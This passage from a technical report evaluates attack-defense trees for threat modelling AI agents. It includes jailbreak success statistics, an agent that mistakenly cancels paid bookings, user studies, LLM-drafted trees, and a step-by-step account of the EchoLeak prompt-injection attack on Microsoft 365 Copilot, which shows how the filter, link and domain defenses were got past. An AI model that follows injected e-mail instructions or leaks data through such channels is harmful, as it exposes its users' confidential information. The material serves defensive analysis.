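The number of attempts can also change which attack is best. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that generates adversarial endings for prompts did better on the first attempt than random changes to letters and capitalization. The random changes overtook it by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they succeeded on 93 percent of requests, compared with 75 percent for the adversarial endings. An OR gate that takes the highest single-attempt rate would therefore select the wrong attack for an attacker who can make many attempts. These figures are for jailbreaks by a user, so they don't carry over to planted text, but the same reversal could occur there.

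The analyst can handle this by choosing a realistic number of attempts and using the success rate for that number at each leaf. But the success rate of an AND branch also depends on what the attacker keeps after a failure. Suppose an attack has two steps that each work 10 percent of the time. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, twenty complete attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18. If the first step leaves a lasting entry in memory, the attacker can try each step twenty times separately, and the probability rises to 0.88² = 0.77. The tree uses the same AND gate for both cases.

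Attackers can also learn from failures, switch to another route or give up. Eisentraut and Křetínský (2019) argue in *Expected cost analysis of attack-defense trees* that a proper analysis of costs and success probabilities has to model these decisions in sequence, which requires structures other than trees. For instance, an attacker might first try a planted text that costs 10 and works half the time, then pay a bribe of 60 only if the text fails. The expected cost is 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40, and it depends on the order of the two attempts. Eisentraut and Křetínský turn the tree into a game between attacker and defender, which requires probabilities for the leaves and more computation than working upward through a tree.

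### Damage without an attacker

In MATRA's corrupted-bookings scenario, the developer asks the OpenClaw agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, and it mistakenly cancels paid ones too. The customers get false cancellation notices, the payment software tries to issue refunds, and the reports show the wrong revenue.

The scenario's risk of 6 reflects the moderate likelihood of the model's mistake, which no control in MATRA's analysis reduces. The harmful update has a high likelihood because the agent can write to the database without restriction. Giving the agent a read-only database account reduces that likelihood to low and the risk to 3. A sandbox doesn't help, because the agent still needs access to the database.

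The read-only account would also stop an attacker from using the agent to corrupt records through the database. But it wouldn't stop theft of customer data or the huge queries that shut down the booking platform, since both only read data. The account would also prevent the agent from doing what the developer asked. A less restrictive control, also in MATRA, is to hold each update until a person confirms it. That person would need to see how many bookings the update affects and notice that the number is too high.

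Accidents also need a different rule at OR gates. Taking the maximum works for attacks because an attacker can choose the easiest route, but nobody chooses between accidents, so the gate should give the chance that at least one occurs. If three independent kinds of mistake each have a 2 percent chance of occurring in a month, the combined chance is 5.9 percent, not 2 percent. Engineers usually calculate fault trees this way.

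Ordinary use also provides the repetition that an attacker would otherwise have to supply. If the agent makes a harmful mistake in one of every 1,000 updates and handles twenty updates a day, the chance of at least one within 50 days is 63 percent, assuming the mistakes are independent.

### Keeping the tree current

The scores in a tree can become outdated within weeks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Anthropic released the next version ten weeks later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

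Attack success rates can differ greatly between models. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. A leaf score from an older model could therefore greatly overstate the risk, or understate it if the developer switches to a cheaper model with weaker resistance.

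Each kind of change affects different parts of the tree:

| Change | What the analyst should review |
|---|---|
| New model | Success rates of attacks, with and without filters, and the rate of honest mistakes |
| New tool | What outside text it brings in, what it can change or send out, and which other tools can use its output |
| New permission | Actions that the tree treats as impossible or subject to approval |
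| New memory or shared storage | Who can write to it, which later sessions read it, and whether it creates a loop |
| New attack technique | Every objective that the technique could achieve |

Recording the model version, the test and its date at each leaf helps show which tests to repeat after a new release. The tree's structure also needs review. Audinot and colleagues warn that analysts often reuse trees from similar systems, and that these may be incomplete or inaccurate for the current one. Last year's tree for the same assistant may have the same problems after an update.

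Van hamme and colleagues argue that the hierarchy at least makes gaps in their trees easy to locate. When a new technique appears, the analyst can identify the objectives it serves and the losses it could cause. Suppose the developer gives OpenClaw access to a calendar. Invitations from strangers would go under indirect prompt injection, and invitations the agent sends would go under data exfiltration. If the agent can send customer records in an invitation and no control limits who receives it, the risk of the customer-data scenario rises from 3 back to 9, despite the sandbox and the controls on e-mail and chat.

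The argument works well for a new technique or channel that fits under an existing objective. It works less well for a new asset, which may need a new root, or a second agent, which may create a loop between existing trees. In those cases, the analyst has to return to the data flow diagram before deciding where to put the new nodes.

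## Evidence from user studies, automated drafting and real incidents

Building an attack-defense tree and keeping it current takes a lot of work. The value of that work depends on whether people can read the tree, analysts or programs can produce it reliably, and it includes the attacks that later occur.

### Can people read and use the trees?

*A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) reports a study of 102 undergraduates at Leiden University. Fifty-three were computer science students with an average of three years' programming experience. The other 49 were mostly studying law, governance or policy, and had an average of two and a half months' programming experience. Both groups had the same 90-minute lecture, could then take a quiz on four existing trees, and had four weeks to draw three trees as graded homework.

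| Questions about | Correct, limited technical background | Correct, computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Root nodes | 91% | 89% |
| Leaf nodes | 40% | 70% |
| Defense nodes | 51% | 61% |
| Attack vectors | 34% | 45% |
| Levels of abstraction | 26% | 37% |

Schiele and Gadyatskaya conclude that a limited technical background is enough, since the groups differed significantly only on leaf nodes. But both groups did poorly on attack vectors and levels of abstraction, answering fewer than half of those questions correctly. The weak result on leaf nodes also matters in practice, because analysts enter scores at the leaves.

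The students did better at drawing. In one task, they redrew a tree from a written description of it, and 64 percent of their trees matched the original on seven measures, such as the number of attack nodes and AND gates. Working from a description is much easier than starting from a system, so this result doesn't show whether two analysts would draw similar trees for the same assistant. When the students chose their own scenarios, one of the researchers judged the refinements largely meaningful in 43 of 87 trees.

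The size and wording of the trees probably matter too. In the quiz, 57 of 63 students found the simplest tree easy to understand, but only 27 of 60 said the same of the most complex one. Schiele and Gadyatskaya deliberately chose trees without technical terms. In an earlier experiment by Lallie, Debattista and Bal, people with a computer science background did much better than others with fault trees and attack graphs, and Schiele and Gadyatskaya suspect that technical labels were part of the reason. The healthcare trees contain many such labels ("session fixation", "agent in the middle"), so a hospital manager may find them harder to understand than the students found theirs.

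Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees*, tested 25 people online, mostly computer science students and researchers. They then repeated the experiment in a classroom with 49 people, nearly all computer engineering students, and analyzed the results from 47 of them.

| Task | Average score, online | Average score, classroom |
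|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions about the notation | 78% | 81% |
| Yes-or-no questions about what a tree means | 91% | 92% |
| Extending or changing a tree | 61% | 75% |

Broccia and colleagues count 60 percent as sufficient, following Italian academic grading. That threshold is low for the first two tasks, where guessing would get about half of the answers right. Changing a tree is closer to an analyst's work, and on that task the online group did not score significantly above 60 percent. Some of them had trouble with the online editor, which may explain part of the gap between the groups, since the classroom group worked on paper.

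Participants in both studies liked the trees. For example, 77 of 88 Leiden students agreed that the trees are useful for communicating attack scenarios. But neither study measured whether people who use a tree make better security decisions. The closest evidence comes from older experiments that compared attack trees with misuse cases, which describe how somebody could abuse a system. Schiele and Gadyatskaya report that Opdahl and Sindre found attack trees more effective, and that a later study with practitioners found similar effects. However, a team that finds more threats can still choose the wrong defenses for them. In a direct test, several teams would get the same system and budget, some would use a tree and others a plain list of threats, and testers would then attack the systems the teams had defended.

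There is also no evidence here that readers understand path scores. Nagaraja and Bahsi cite the Leiden study as showing that attack-defense trees support explainable risk reasoning, but the trees in that study had no scores or other attributes.

### Can programs draft them?

People also miss threats when they work by hand. Schiele and Gadyatskaya describe an experiment in which students using STRIDE found threats that were largely correct but overlooked many others. Language models could help by producing a first draft for an analyst to correct.

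*From Attack Trees to Attack-Defense Trees with Generative AI* (De Allende, Sultan and Apvrille, 2024) describes a tool that proposes countermeasures for a finished attack tree. The researchers compared its output with an engineer's trees, using their own metrics for correctness and completeness, and found it comparable to the work of an associate-level security engineer. The tool did better when it had separate data on mitigations as well as the language model.

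*THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) generates attack trees from an application's source code. One agent reads the code and describes the system, and another writes the threats in a fixed format that covers the attacker, their access, what they can do and the resulting harm. A person can correct both outputs before the program continues. For each threat, other agents then draw an attack tree, match its steps to known techniques and suggest mitigations. Ordinary code checks each output for missing fields and invalid references, but it can't catch a well-formed step that is wrong.

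The program matches each step to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques that is separate from ATLAS. A small language model turns the text of each step and each technique into 768 numbers, and the program picks the technique whose numbers are most similar to the step's.

Leo and colleagues at Amazon Web Services tested the program on seven sample applications, including a chatbot and a healthcare analytics system. They also asked the same model to produce everything in one conversation, without the separate agents or the similarity search. The quality scores run from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is "acceptable" and 0.75 is "good". The score for technique matching is the share of matches that the raters found defensible.

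| Average result | ThreatForest | Single conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat statements | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Technique matching | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Mitigations | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

The separate agents produced far more steps and slightly better trees, but the single conversation did better on everything else. Five conversations cost no more than one ThreatForest run, so a fairer comparison of coverage would combine the results of five. Both approaches used Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and current models would probably do better with either approach.

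Language models produced all of these scores. Three rated each item, and a fourth could confirm or lower their ratings but not raise them. A judge from a different model family agreed on 12 of 14 technique matches. Leo and colleagues are still collecting labels from human experts. They acknowledge that the raters may miss the same things as the program, especially in the single conversation, where a model from the same family as the raters chose the techniques.

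The low matching score is fairly clearly due to the program accepting even weak similarities, so that it found a match for 1,584 of the 1,585 steps that were not preconditions. It also matches preconditions, which often aren't techniques. In the chatbot example, one precondition is that an insider already has permission to read the database of past conversations, and the program labels this "Serverless Execution".

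The trees also contain few preconditions, about 100 among 1,685 steps, or about one per tree. ThreatForest estimates how likely an attacker is to reach each node, but it gives every precondition a probability of 1, so it treats the insider's permission as certain even if few employees have it. Because it draws each tree separately, a compromised account that enables two threats appears twice, with no link between the copies. An analyst would have to add most of the preconditions and merge the duplicates by hand.

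In *SynAT* (2026), human analysts reviewed 121 trees that a program had assembled from online discussions. They rejected 19, 13 because Huawei's security database already covered the attack and 6 because the trees were hard to understand. That is a good acceptance rate for a general library, but an accepted tree may still describe an attack that is impossible in a specific system, such as one hospital's assistant.

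The strongest evidence for automated drafting comes from car security. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, describes a system called DefenseWeaver. The system starts from a structured description of a vehicle's components, including their software versions, connections and debugging ports, and finds every route from an entry point to the target. One language model agent draws a small tree for each component on a route, a second joins these trees and sends back any that don't fit together, and a third rates the risk.

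In four automotive projects, DefenseWeaver identified 11 attack paths that penetration testers confirmed and manufacturers or suppliers then fixed. Yang and colleagues also report that it did better than human experts in six scenarios, most of all in novelty. A successful attack on the real product is much better evidence than a high rating from a model or a match with someone else's tree. But the 11 confirmed paths don't show how many attacks the trees missed.

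The approach should carry over to assistants whose developers can describe every component and connection in the same detail, but one rule would need to change. DefenseWeaver drops any route that returns to an earlier component, on the grounds that compromising it again adds nothing. In agents with memory, this rule would hide reinfection after a cleanup.

Its scoring rule, however, may be worth borrowing. Like the healthcare trees, it rates a path by its hardest requirements, but it rates time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment separately and then adds the five results. If one step needs rare expertise and another needs expensive equipment, both count towards the score, whereas the healthcare trees would count only the harder step.

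### EchoLeak and the tree for leaked records

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their e-mail and files. In June 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs published an attack on it called EchoLeak, in which an outsider could obtain confidential information by sending an employee an e-mail, even if the employee didn't click on anything. Microsoft recorded the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

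The attack can be compared with the healthcare tree for leaked records (G2). The comparison is only an illustration, because it uses one well-known case and trees that appeared the following year.

| Stage of EchoLeak | Place in the G2 tree |
|---|---|
| An outsider sends an e-mail that contains instructions for the model | Missing. The tree first requires control of the prompt channel |
| Copilot retrieves the e-mail while answering an employee's question | Missing |
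| The model follows the instructions | Matches prompt injection |
| The model picks out confidential information from the material it has retrieved | Partly matches reading what passes through the user's session |
| The answer includes an image address that contains the information, and the employee's browser requests the image | Missing |

Giving indirect injection its own path, as in the redrawn G1 branch, would add the first two stages but not the last, where a control could have stopped the leak however the attacker worded the e-mail.

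The G2 tree would have directed a security team to prompt injection, the right general area. But better logins and safer devices would have made no difference, because the attacker didn't need an account. A filter for injected instructions would not have been enough either, since Copilot already had one. Nagaraja and Bahsi mention controls that limit the damage, such as narrowing the data a system can access, which would have helped. However, a control on outgoing data has no obvious place in their tree.

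The OpenClaw tree for stolen customer data comes closer because it includes both the image route and a control for it. An analyst with that tree would have examined the image route, although such attacks were already public knowledge when Van hamme and colleagues drew the tree.

Even the right place would not have been enough, because Copilot had defenses there too. Aim Labs got past each of them:

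```
Copilot leaks confidential data  (SAND)
    an outsider's e-mail enters the model's context
    the model follows the e-mail
        defense: filter injected instructions
            attack: word them as advice to the human reader
    the answer carries the data out
        defense: block outgoing data  (OR)
            remove links to outside sites
                attack: use a link format that the filter misses
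            limit the sites that the browser may contact
                attack: go through a permitted Microsoft service
```

This attack is a good argument for putting attack nodes below defense nodes, which the healthcare trees don't do. An analyst who drew only the three defenses might have thought the path was closed. Asking how an attacker would defeat each defense gives testers something specific to try, such as every link format the application can display. No effective defense kept the e-mail out of the context. Separating outside mail from confidential files would have added one, but it would have made the assistant somewhat less useful, because its purpose is to search both.

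The severity scores also differ. Microsoft rated the flaw as a low-complexity network attack that needs no privileges or user interaction. This gives an exploitability of 3.89, the same as for prompt injection in the healthcare papers. But Microsoft's base score was 9.3, while a branch of the G2 tree can't score more than 7.5. Microsoft set the scope to "changed" and included a small loss of integrity, and the healthcare scoring allows neither under G2.

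A fairer way to test whether trees anticipate attacks would be to freeze a tree on a given date, collect every relevant incident from the following year, and count how many have a complete path in the tree. The incidents without one would be the most useful for improving the method.

### What validation the main studies have

Nobody has published such a test for the healthcare or OpenClaw trees. Each is a case study scored by its own authors. For lack of space, Nagaraja and Bahsi work out the risks only for G1 in the attack-tree paper, and they list validation by healthcare professionals and security practitioners as future work.

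One of their ratings shows why a second rater would help. For unauthorized medical procedures, they rate the likelihood of prompt injection at 4 out of 5 and of manipulating the orchestrator at 2 to 3. They choose 3 as a balance and multiply it by an impact of 4 to get a risk of 12. But their own rule is to use the most plausible path. If prompt injection is enough, the likelihood should be 4 and the risk 16. If the attacker also has to manipulate the orchestrator, the harder step should set the likelihood, which could be as low as 2, for a risk of 8. Independent raters would at least have to agree on which of these attacks they were scoring.
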